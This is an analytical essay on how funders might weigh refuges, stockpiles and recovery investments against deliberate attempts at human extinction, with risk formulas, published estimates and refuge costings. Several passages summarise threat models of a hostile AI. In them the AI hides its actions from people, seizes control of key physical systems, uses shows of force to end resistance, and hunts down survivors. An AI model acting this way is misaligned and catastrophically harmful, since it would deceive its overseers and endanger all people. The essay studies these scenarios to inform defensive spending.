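# Prioritizing resilience spending against deliberate human extinction

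## The spending decision and the three layers of defence

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage across the whole world, such as a large asteroid impact, a nuclear war or an unusually lethal pandemic. Most would leave survivors who could rebuild. The extinction tail is the small share of possible catastrophes in which nobody survives or humanity never recovers. Governments and philanthropists who want to shrink that tail can try to stop catastrophes from starting or spreading, and they can prepare for the aftermath so that at least some people survive.

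Preparation for the aftermath takes three main forms. A refuge is a place equipped in advance so that its occupants survive a global catastrophe and help humanity recover. A stockpile is a supply of goods, such as food or respirators, bought and stored beforehand. A recovery investment helps survivors feed themselves and rebuild. One example is research on resilient foods, which people could produce at scale when sunlight or normal farming fails.

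A funder with a limited budget has to choose among these measures and weigh them against prevention. Most estimates of their value assume a hazard that does not respond to defences, such as an asteroid. Someone who wants everyone dead might plan around a bunker, so a dollar that buys much safety against an asteroid may buy little against that person.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) set out a framework for this kind of choice in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They note that harmful events with some unprecedented feature happen all the time, yet nearly all of them pose essentially no risk of extinction. They attribute this to three layers of defence that a catastrophe has to get through before it can cause extinction.

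Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. People tend to notice and abandon activities that hurt them, so a harmful process must either need little human help or continue despite that tendency. Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Once the damage is obvious, people may cooperate to contain it, though some processes move too fast or make cooperation harder. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Humanity has some resilience without planning for it, because people live scattered across the planet, some out of contact for months and some with several years of stored food.

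The layers overlap. For example, a store of respirators can slow a pandemic and keep the last unaffected people alive, so it serves both response and resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually use "resilience" to mean only humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word much more broadly, applying it to everything from AI-enabled attacks to shocks in the labour market.

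### How a catastrophe could reach everyone

They describe five ways the resilience layer could fail, and what a refuge or a food store could do varies among them.

Three of the routes are direct: the catastrophe itself kills everyone, so it has to reach everyone. A ubiquity risk, such as a deadly gamma-ray burst striking the whole planet, is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. A vector risk, such as a pandemic, involves a hazard that people carry with them, but it would still have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and the occupants of shelters. A hazard that is neither everywhere nor carried by people could reach the last survivor by chance only through extraordinary bad luck, a possibility that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside. The remaining direct route is agency risk, in which a catastrophe reaches everyone because an agent, human or machine, deliberately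 tries to make it do so.

The other two routes are indirect. A habitat risk ruins the environment that people depend on, as when dust from an asteroid impact prevents farming for years. A capability risk removes something society needs for its long-term survival. Civilisation might collapse and fail to recover, leaving humanity to die out centuries later in a disaster that an advanced society would have avoided easily. The most extreme indirect risks are hard to distinguish from direct ones. A catastrophe that killed 99.9999% of eight billion people would technically be indirect, because about 8,000 would survive, but anything that reaches so many people probably has some way of reaching nearly all of them.

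Self-sufficient shelters look useful against vector and habitat risks. The paper's only suggestion against ubiquity risks is eventually settling other planets. Agency risk is harder to place, as its definition by elimination suggests. A non-deliberate hazard leaves gaps in its coverage, and refuges work by putting people in those gaps, but an agent can seek them out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that intent may help a threat get through the resilience layer by allowing "anticipation of and response to possible survival plans". They don't quantify this effect, but they suggest that isolated, permanently staffed underground refuges might help against agency risks as well as vector risks.

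That sentence combines two abilities that a funder has good reason to separate. An attacker who anticipates can use only what they know before the attack. To respond afterwards, the attacker must still be around and able to observe survivors and act.

### Three classes of threat

The difference between anticipating and responding gives three classes of threat.

- A **non-deliberate hazard** is a natural event or an accident, and its course does not depend on what the defender builds. An asteroid strike is the plain case.
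- A **one-time attack** is a deliberate act, possibly planned around known defences, after which the attacker no longer intervenes. A terrorist group that releases an engineered pathogen and then has no further part in events is an example.
- A **persistent adversary** goes on observing survivors and adjusting its actions after the catastrophe has begun. An AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives, and keeps at it, would belong here.

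Malicious origins and agency risk do not always coincide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the terrorist pandemic as malicious in origin but as a vector risk in its final phase, because it reaches the last people through contagion, not the terrorists' continued effort. In their AI example, nobody meant to create the danger, but it ends as an agency risk. The final phase matters more for a refuge, because a pathogen, once released, cannot target a shelter that its makers didn't know about.

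In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes his team's study of whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. The team concluded that none of the scenarios they examined could happen by accident. The AI would need four things: an objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human support. It would need the last because killing everyone would take further action even after society began to collapse. If that is right, such an adversary, unlike an asteroid, would have reason to go after survivors, and a refuge would have to withstand further attacks as well as the original disaster.

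A single score for "all hazards" hides these differences. Zhuang and Bier (2007) made the same criticism of emergency planning that covers terrorism and natural disasters together without modelling how terrorists respond.

### The formula

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the three layers as a product. For a given risk over a given period, say until 2100, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

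The first factor, c, is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. The second, g, is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global. The third, e, is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Refuges, stockpiles and recovery investments mainly affect e.

If c is 0.10, g is 0.20 and e is 0.05, all invented values, then p is 0.001, or one in a thousand. The table compares halving one factor with subtracting 0.04 from it, while the other two stay fixed.

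| Factor | Starting value | p after halving it | p after cutting it by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| g | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
| e | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

Halving any factor halves p. Subtracting 0.04 from e reduces p much more than subtracting it from g, because 0.04 is most of e and only a fifth of g. The value of spending on a layer therefore depends on how many times the available money could halve its factor.

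Some factors are hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits, g is close to 1 and no one can do much to contain the damage, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on response and fund deflection and food security instead. The same logic applies to deliberate threats. If a persistent adversary could find and defeat nearly any refuge, e is close to 1, refuges barely reduce it, and the money should go to prevention. If a one-time attacker planned badly, or planned before the refuge existed, halving e may be cheap. A funder cannot tell from the formula which case applies.

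### What the next dollar buys

Marginal cost-effectiveness is the risk reduction that the next dollar buys. Average cost-effectiveness is the total risk reduction divided by the total cost. A funder deciding where to send new money needs the marginal figure, but published estimates are often averages.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give an average. They put the cost of a century of health systems that meet minimal international standards at around $250 billion, and they assumed that this would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. The figure does not reveal whether the first $10 billion would do most of the work, or what a further $10 billion would add. (For smaller attacks and outbreaks they assumed a 20% cut. They chose the much lower figure for extinction because a threat on that scale would probably be designed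 to overcome medical countermeasures, an early hint of what a carry-over factor measures: the proportional cut in extinction risk from deliberate threats, divided by the cut in risk from non-deliberate hazards.)

The average value of past spending can differ greatly from the value of the next dollar. In an essay on research funding, Cotton-Barratt argued that in fields with many separate problems, benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of the money spent, because people take the cheap opportunities first. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to what the field has already received. If spending has grown from $1 million to $100 million, the average dollar of that increase bought more than four times what the next one will buy. Cotton-Barratt offers this as a first approximation that breaks down at the very beginning and end of a field. It may also fit refuges badly,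 since a half-built refuge might protect nobody and the last dollar of construction could be worth more than the first.

Where returns do diminish, a large enough budget should go to all three layers, which is the best-known conclusion of the 2020 paper. Suppose the first halving of c costs $20 million and the second $80 million, while the first halving of g costs $50 million and the first halving of e costs $60 million. A funder with $20 million should spend it all on prevention. A funder with $130 million can halve each factor once, which cuts p to an eighth of its original value. Spending the same sum only on prevention would halve c twice, cutting p to a quarter, with $30 million left over. The essay *concave and convex altruism* gives a rule of thumb for this, which is to fund the option with the best marginal return until another option beats it.

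Cotton-Barratt and colleagues hold that defence in depth tends to be optimal only if total spending is relatively large. That total includes every funder's spending, so a foundation need not balance its own spending across all three layers if others already fund two of them. It can do more by funding the layer that others have underfunded.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, examined nuclear philanthropy some years ago and found that measures that act after the first use of a nuclear weapon received at most one-thirtieth of the money. These measures included hotlines and research on containing a limited war as well as civil defence and food stores, so the share for resilience alone was probably smaller. Founders Pledge listed several possible reasons, including the hawkish reputation of such work since the Cold War, the awkwardness of defending it to a foundation's board, and a belief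 that it would be futile. Embarrassment is a bad reason to avoid funding shelters, because it can leave a cost-effective opportunity to other donors. But a donor who doubts that shelters would work may be right, and there is more reason for doubt when the threat is a deliberate attacker.

### Two limits of the framework

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis divides money between layers of defence for one risk, or one fixed basket of risks, but not between risks. This limits its use for resilience spending, because a refuge can protect against several threats. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 from non-deliberate hazards and one in 1,000 from deliberate threats, and a refuge cuts the first by half but the second by only 5%. Each risk then falls by one in 20,000, because the refuge is ten times less effective against deliberate threats but those threats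 are ten times larger. Assessing the refuge against either risk alone would miss half of its benefit. Martin and Pindyck (2015) warn more generally in *Averting catastrophes* that a society facing several potential catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth its cost when considered alone.

They also acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers and between risks. In their example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment but also happen to hinder an attacker. The omission is more serious for deliberate threats, because attackers may react to a refuge programme by giving up or changing their plans. Money meant for e would then alter c and g as well.

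Selection can also raise e when c falls, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose c is 0.10, made up of 0.08 from crude attackers, who never get past the resilience layer, and 0.02 from skilled ones, who get past it half the time. Let g be 0.20 for both. The overall e is then 0.10, and p is 0.002. Now suppose a policing programme halves c to 0.05 by stopping only crude attackers. Skilled attackers make up a larger share of those who remain, so e doubles to 0.20. The formula still holds, but p stays at 0.002 even though c has halved.

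Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much such dependence between safeguards can raise the chance that all of them fail. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail a tenth of the time, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. The 2020 formula allows for this in principle, because g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed, but an analyst has to estimate them that way. For a deliberate threat, e is the chance that nobody survives an attacker who has already beaten prevention and response, so a figure taken from asteroid or famine studies will probably be too low.

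## Estimating the threat and valuing a reduction in it

To value a refuge or stockpile against a deliberate attacker, a funder needs to estimate the chance that somebody with real means tries to kill everyone and the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the two gives the extinction risk from deliberate threats.

### Why there is no record to count

Analysts of natural hazards can start from physical evidence. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites an annual probability of about one in 100 million for an asteroid or comet impact that ends humanity. No such frequencies exist for human-made catastrophes, so most studies of them rely on simulations, heavy assumptions or specialists' opinions.

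A successful attempt at human extinction would leave nobody to record it. The means to cause extinction have also existed for less than a century, if they exist at all, so humanity's long survival before then is weak evidence about the danger now.

The record since 1945 is also weak evidence about the threat. Suppose that no capable agent has attempted extinction in those 80 years, and that attempts occur at random at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of 80 years without an attempt is exp(−80r), which falls below 5% only if r exceeds about 0.037. At the usual 5% threshold, we therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly four attempts a century. The record is also consistent with a rate of zero, and the rate is unlikely to stay constant as the relevant technology spreads.

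Smaller attacks happen often enough to be counted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found roughly one bioterrorist incident a year, nearly all without deaths, and 18 cases of actual or possible use of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. But such a count includes many attacks by people who never wanted humanity to end.

### Who would want everyone dead

In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres asked which agents would cause an existential catastrophe if they had the means. Existential risk researchers had hardly discussed this question, and had written far more about dangerous technologies than about the people who might use them.

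Torres's later chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* sorts dangerous agents by their goals, which are largely independent of their motives. It lists four goals: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. An agent with any of the first three might cause extinction by doing more damage than intended, but only the last gives a reason to target a remote community that threatens no one.

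Some groups have held that aim. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons specifically to cause human extinction, and that the Gaia Liberation Front, an environmental group, called for the end of the human species. Another group, R.I.S.E., wanted to destroy most of humanity, which falls under the first aim. None of these groups was capable of a catastrophic attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also found no evidence that any state programme had tried to build a weapon that could end humanity, though they thought deterrence could give a state a reason to.

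The agent need not be human. Torres's earlier IEET essay, *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, puts artificial intelligence first among the agents that might wipe out humanity, and allows that it could do so out of indifference as well as hostility.

A few people have wanted human extinction, but so far none of them has had the means to cause it. An analyst might reasonably put the expected number of capable attempts this century anywhere from 0.01 to 1. This range is a judgement, and someone who expects dangerous technology to become cheap would set the upper end higher.

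### Whether an attempt could reach everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, was published in May 2025. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. To try to disprove it, they worked out what an AI would have to do with nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) to leave no survivors, not just to cause society to collapse.

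The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's main findings. For nuclear weapons, the team found no plausible way for an AI to overcome the existing constraints. They could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They found that geoengineering was a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Overall, they concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but not impossible.

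The pathogen result is encouraging for resilience. The main obstacle the team identified was reaching communities that would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and a good refuge is a community that has prepared to do that. The finding also depends on the state of technology, because better robots would make it easier to meet one of the team's four conditions, that the AI could keep running without human maintainers. The team judged that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

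The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later that the team had asked the wrong question. It argued that people who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough force to end resistance. It cited the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. An AI that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three technologies that RAND had examined.

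This reply doesn't change RAND's physical findings, since a nuclear winter would be equally deadly whether or not an AI caused it. But it weakens two of the four conditions, because an AI already in charge would have less need to hide its actions and would, by definition, control the key physical systems. It would still need the objective of extinction, and many agents that wanted power would have no use for human extinction. The two accounts imply different kinds of refuge for a funder to consider. A refuge has to outlast the attack if the attacker must finish quickly, but it might have to stay hidden permanently if the attacker has unlimited time.

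Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a structure that accommodates both accounts. They write the risk that passes through a catastrophe as

p_cat × (1 − Q_cat)

where p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI and Q_cat is the probability of avoiding every permanent endpoint once it has happened. The first term corresponds to c × g in the three-layer formula and the second to e, except that their endpoints include permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction and irreversible collapse. They then add a separate term for permanent outcomes that arrive without any such catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of control. The three-layer formula leaves this out, and a bloodless takeover of the kind the Observatory fears could fall under it.

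Sienicki and Sienicki offer no numerical estimate. They insist that each step towards extinction needs its own evidence, so proving that AI could disrupt the world economy would not prove that it could kill the last survivor.

RAND gave no probability either, but an analyst can use its conditions to set a rough range. The analyst can leave out the objective, which belongs to the chance of an attempt, and assume that a hostile AI has a 10% chance of meeting each of the other three conditions. The chance of meeting all three would then be 1 in 1,000 if the conditions were independent and 1 in 10 if they always occurred together. The answer should lie between the two, because an AI that can deceive people for years probably has other abilities as well.

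Combining that range with 0.01 to 1 attempts gives an extinction risk from one in 100,000 to one in ten. This range is too wide, because the two inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If each input's range is a 90% interval, and the inputs are independent and lognormally distributed, the 90% interval for their product runs from about one in 26,000 to one in 39. The inputs are illustrative, but no one has measured better ones.

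### What published estimates measure

Most published estimates don't break the risk down this way, and few separate deliberate from accidental extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from biological threats in three ways.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's first source was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance for a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that the respondents had no training in calibration and that the survey did not adjust for who chose to answer.

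The second method started from a risk assessment of research on dangerous pathogens, which put the annual chance that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. The method doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind. It also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in an existential catastrophe, which gave between 1.6 and 80 chances in 100 million per year. The one-in-10,000 figure matters most here because it serves as e, and the paper calls it "somewhat arbitrary".

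The third method extrapolated from smaller attacks. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than x people is proportional to x raised to a negative power. With an exponent of −0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks that large end in extinction, the estimated extinction risk is 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gave 0.5 in a million.

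The method extrapolates from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills billions, so changing the exponent from −0.5 to −0.6 would lower the result about ninefold. It also assumes that an attacker who wants extinction differs from the attackers in the record only in scale, which Torres's distinction between aims gives some reason to doubt.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie, who was then running Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, put the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival at 1% to 3% within our lifetimes, and thought that a plan beginning with protective equipment could at least halve it. This was a personal judgement, not based on a model. The two historical models in the 2017 paper had given a much lower figure, at most 0.014% over a century, but the paper acknowledged that they left out future advances in biotechnology,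 which it described as the main source of risk.

Such judgements can change a lot. In the same interview, Snyder-Beattie said he had once put the chance of extinction from one class of engineered organism at 1% to 2%, but lowered it to perhaps 0.25% after nearly all the scientists in the field agreed not to build it.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected opinions more systematically. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament recruited 170 people, half of them subject experts and half superforecasters, who had proved accurate on short-term questions. Participants forecast alone, then debated in groups, and typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

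According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. The median domain expert gave 20% and 6%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of e, the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. This is about one in nine for the superforecasters and three in ten for the experts. The experts therefore thought a catastrophe was both more likely to happen and more likely to lead to extinction if it did.

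*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants' views converged little after months of debate, and that they disagreed most about AI. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, suggests that participants gave AI the highest extinction risk because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. If so, the risk of deliberate extinction already accounts for much of the total.

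The superforecasters' median estimate for biological extinction was around 0.01%, at least 100 times lower than Snyder-Beattie's figure. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since funders' worries about spreading hazardous information led the organisers to keep extinction by pathogens out of the main debate, and only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on it.

Estimates vary partly because they define the outcome differently. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 16% covers existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. The term "p(doom)", AI researchers' shorthand for their guesses, is also ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some researchers mean literal extinction while others use the term more broadly, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Before using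 any of these numbers, a funder should check which outcome and period the estimate covers, and then estimate what share of the risk is deliberate.

### From probability to lives and money

Suppose a $100 million programme cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, it saves 8,200 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. It will almost certainly save nobody, because the 8,200 is an average over a million equally likely futures and the programme prevents extinction in only one of them.

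The programme would still be cheap for a government that counted only its own citizens. In the United States, with 330 million people, it would save 330 lives in expectation, at about $300,000 each. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million. Even if the programme were only a twentieth as effective, it would cost less per life saved than the low estimate.

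In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley apply this argument to a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The package costs less than $400 billion, and they assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since that is at least five in nine of the world's people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. The package therefore saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for a decade. About 79% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if future generations are ignored.

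The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think 0.5 points is more reasonable. With the other inputs unchanged, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so their conclusion would still hold if the reduction were somewhat smaller than 0.1 points.

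The argument applies much better to prevention than to refuges. Preventing a catastrophe saves 8.2 billion people, while a successful refuge saves its occupants and nearly everyone else still dies. If the $100 million buys a refuge for 1,000 people, and it too lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, then in expectation it saves a thousandth of a life among people now alive, at $100 billion per life. Shulman and Thornley accept this. They class refuges among the goods that do little for the present generation, and suggest that governments should fund them to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for humanity's long-term prospects.

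### Counting future generations

The main justification for a refuge's cost is the people who would live afterwards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of ten billion for another 1.6 million years, about the lifespan of *Homo erectus*. Extinction would then mean the loss of 1.6 × 10^16 life-years. Cutting its probability by one in a million saves 16 billion life-years in expectation, so the $100 million programme costs less than a cent per life-year. If only the 8,200 present lives saved in expectation are counted, at 50 years each, the price is about $240 per life-year. The lower price also applies to the refuge for 1,000 people, provided that its occupants repopulate the world.

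Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied this reasoning to their $250 billion programme to improve health systems, which they assumed would cut extinction risk by 1%. The table shows the cost of saving one year of life under each of their methods, first with future years counted in full and then with them discounted by 5% a year.

| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, no discount | Cost per life-year, 5% discount |
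|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Without discounting, the programme's cost per life-year is low under every method, but with discounting, only the survey's figures bring it below $100,000, a common limit for health spending in rich countries. To justify the programme, a funder who gives little weight to the distant future therefore has to believe that the risk is much higher than the two historical models imply. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the threshold at about one in 10,000 per year.

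Discounting has such a large effect because, at a rate of 5%, a constant yearly benefit is never worth more than 20 times its yearly value, however long it lasts. The Taiwanese economists object that ordinary rates of 3% to 8% lead people to ignore the future of the species, and they use a rate of zero in their main model. Others deny that the non-existence of future people is nearly so large a loss. Shulman and Thornley add that if the loss is overwhelming, it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny cuts in risk, which no democracy would accept.

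Ethics aside, there is also reason to expect a shorter future, because surviving one threat leaves humanity exposed to the others. If these carry a combined risk of 0.1% a year indefinitely, the expected future lasts 1,000 years instead of 1.6 million, and the price of a life-year in the example rises from under a cent to $10. A very high estimate of the threat can therefore weaken the case for resilience, unless the danger is likely to fade. Someone who thinks the next century is uniquely dangerous and later ones will be safe can keep most of the original value.

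### Why extremes dominate the average

When estimates span several orders of magnitude, the largest one accounts for nearly all of the average. The top figures from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods are 2%, from an informal survey at one conference, and 0.008% and 0.014%, from two models. Their mean is 0.67%, and 99% of it comes from the survey. Without the survey, the mean falls to 0.011%. Whether to trust the survey therefore matters more to the average than everything in the two models.

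The same thing happens within a single model. In the illustrative range above, from one in 26,000 to one in 39, the middle estimate is 0.1% but the mean is about 0.7%. The most dangerous 5% of cases account for about 60% of that mean. This is why Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that uncertainty is no cause for reassurance. If the best guess is very low, widening the range around it usually raises the mean. The mean therefore depends on the least understood part of the distribution.

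Averaging costs instead of benefits produces the opposite error. Suppose a life-year is equally likely to cost $0.125 or $1,600. The average cost is about $800. But a dollar buys eight life-years in the first case and almost none in the second. On average it buys about four, at 25 cents each. A funder who wants to save as many years of life as possible should use the second calculation, because it divides the money spent by the expected benefit.

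The most dangerous cases are probably those with the most capable attackers, against whom a refuge works least well. Suppose a refuge halves extinction risk in the milder 95% of cases and cuts it by only 5% in the worst 5%. Its average effectiveness across all cases is 48%. But since about 60% of the risk comes from the worst cases, the refuge removes only 23% of the total. Multiplying average risk by average effectiveness would make the refuge look more than twice as valuable as it is.

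## Costing refuges

Published estimates of the cost of a refuge range from about $1 million to $20 billion. These estimates are based on different catastrophes, lengths of stay, and views of the survivors' purpose.

### What a refuge has to do

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) treats building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then enable a recovery that people outside could not have managed without them. If any of these conditions fails, the refuge may still save its occupants, but it does not reduce the risk of extinction.

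The chance that a refuge makes the difference is therefore a product:

chance of a global catastrophe × chance that the occupants survive it × chance that recovery depends on them

With invented values of 0.1%, 10% and 30%, the product is 0.003%, or three in 100,000. If the refuge costs $2 billion, each one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk costs about $67 million. But if recovery depends on the occupants only 1% of the time rather than 30%, because plenty of other people usually survive, the same cut costs $2 billion.

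Multiplying the average chance that a refuge's occupants survive by the average chance that recovery then depends on them can mislead here too, because the occupants are most likely to survive the catastrophes in which they are least needed. Suppose that half of global catastrophes are mild and half are severe. In the mild half, the occupants survive 90% of the time, and recovery then depends on them 1% of the time. In the severe half, they survive 5% of the time, and recovery then depends on them 90% of the time. The refuge therefore matters in 2.7% of catastrophes, whereas multiplying the averages, 47.5% and 45.5%, gives 22%.

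### The case for building one

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than those in space. He knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity from a range of threats. Repopulating the planet from 100 people would take thousands of years, which he considered a small setback compared with extinction.

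The figure of 100 people comes from Hanson's *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). Genetic studies suggest that groups of about 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas, so Hanson assumed that 100 survivors living close together would be enough. He called the number somewhat arbitrary and thought that many thousands might be needed if survivors were scattered across the world. If the 100 could return to farming and then grow as fast as early farmers did, he expected humanity to regain its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years.

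Hanson's argument for refuges depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If they differ little, a disaster strong enough to kill nearly everyone will usually kill everyone, and only prevention helps. But when some people are much more likely to survive because they live in remote places or have stored food, a disaster may well leave a population close to the minimum needed to recover, and a refuge could make up the shortfall.

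To illustrate this, he extended the statistical pattern of war deaths to disasters that kill almost everybody. If people differ little, a disaster kills everyone about once in 1,000 years. If they differ a lot, a disaster leaves fewer than 100 survivors about once in 500,000 years, and halving the number of survivors needed would cut that rate by about a quarter. These rates extrapolate far beyond any recorded war, so they are not forecasts. They imply that refuges help most when people differ a lot, which is also when extinction is least likely. Even a perfect refuge would then remove only about 0.02 percentage points of risk per century.

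Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argued instead from hazards that nobody has foreseen. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in ways they cannot predict, so they add barriers that work whatever the cause of the failure, such as lifeboats on a ship. An isolated underground refuge would do the same for humanity. Jebari proposed about 150 occupants of fertile age, chosen by lot like jurors and replaced every year or so. They would have indoor farms, a small nuclear reactor and provisions for a few decades.

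Jebari estimated the refuge's cost by comparing it with an Ohio-class submarine, rather than by costing its components. The submarine has a reactor and a crew of 155, and its price is $2 billion. He said the refuge might cost ten times as much. At $2 billion, a refuge for 155 people would cost about $13 million per occupant. He roughly estimated that a Moon colony of 80 people would cost $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year to run.

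Jebari and Hanson also disagree about what to put inside a refuge. Jebari would include solar panels, manufacturing equipment and databases of scientific knowledge, so that survivors could restart industry without easily extracted coal and oil. Hanson thought that most such equipment would soon break down or prove useless to such a small group, and suggested recruiting hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Hanson's version is cheaper and puts survival first, but its occupants would probably take much longer to rebuild.

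### Where refuges would not help

Beckstead asked whether a refuge would matter in each of the catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed. He concluded that in most of them it would not.

| Beckstead's category | Examples | Why a refuge adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Hostile AI, alien invasion, runaway nanotechnology | The occupants would die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | People outside could recover unaided |
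| Not addressed by refuges | Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | The environmental damage is permanent or lasts too long |
| Food crisis | Asteroid impact, supervolcano, nuclear winter | The refuge's food is a tiny share of what the world has left |
| Social collapse | Very severe pandemic or world war | Many people with useful skills survive elsewhere |

He was least dismissive of refuges in food crises and social collapse. After a failed harvest, there might be enough food for some people but not all, and fighting or equal sharing could leave everyone without enough. People in a secret, well-stocked refuge might avoid that. After a collapse, they might be the only survivors with food, tools and skills in one place and the ability to coordinate.

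Some of this protection already exists. Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, which reportedly have room for its whole population and food for four and a half months. In 2014, the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, which typically had crews of over 100 and could stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern infrastructure and avoid outsiders.

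Bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples are imperfect substitutes for purpose-built refuges. The bunkers and submarines would run out of food within months. Isolated peoples can support themselves indefinitely, but Beckstead grants that they might be less likely to rebuild an industrial civilisation. A funder who cares only about biological survival should therefore give these substitutes a lot of weight, and one who cares about regaining lost technology should give them less.

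Beckstead found only two cases in which the occupants of a refuge might be the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and the cobalt bomb, a hypothetical nuclear weapon meant to produce long-lasting fallout. He doubted both. It would be extremely hard for a pandemic to reach every isolated group. There is no public record of anyone building a cobalt bomb, and its fallout would probably be too uneven to kill everyone.

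Refuges are easier to design for natural disasters, but on Beckstead's analysis such disasters almost never make refuges necessary. The case for a refuge is therefore strongest for a one-time deliberate attack, since a persistent adversary belongs in his "too destructive" category.

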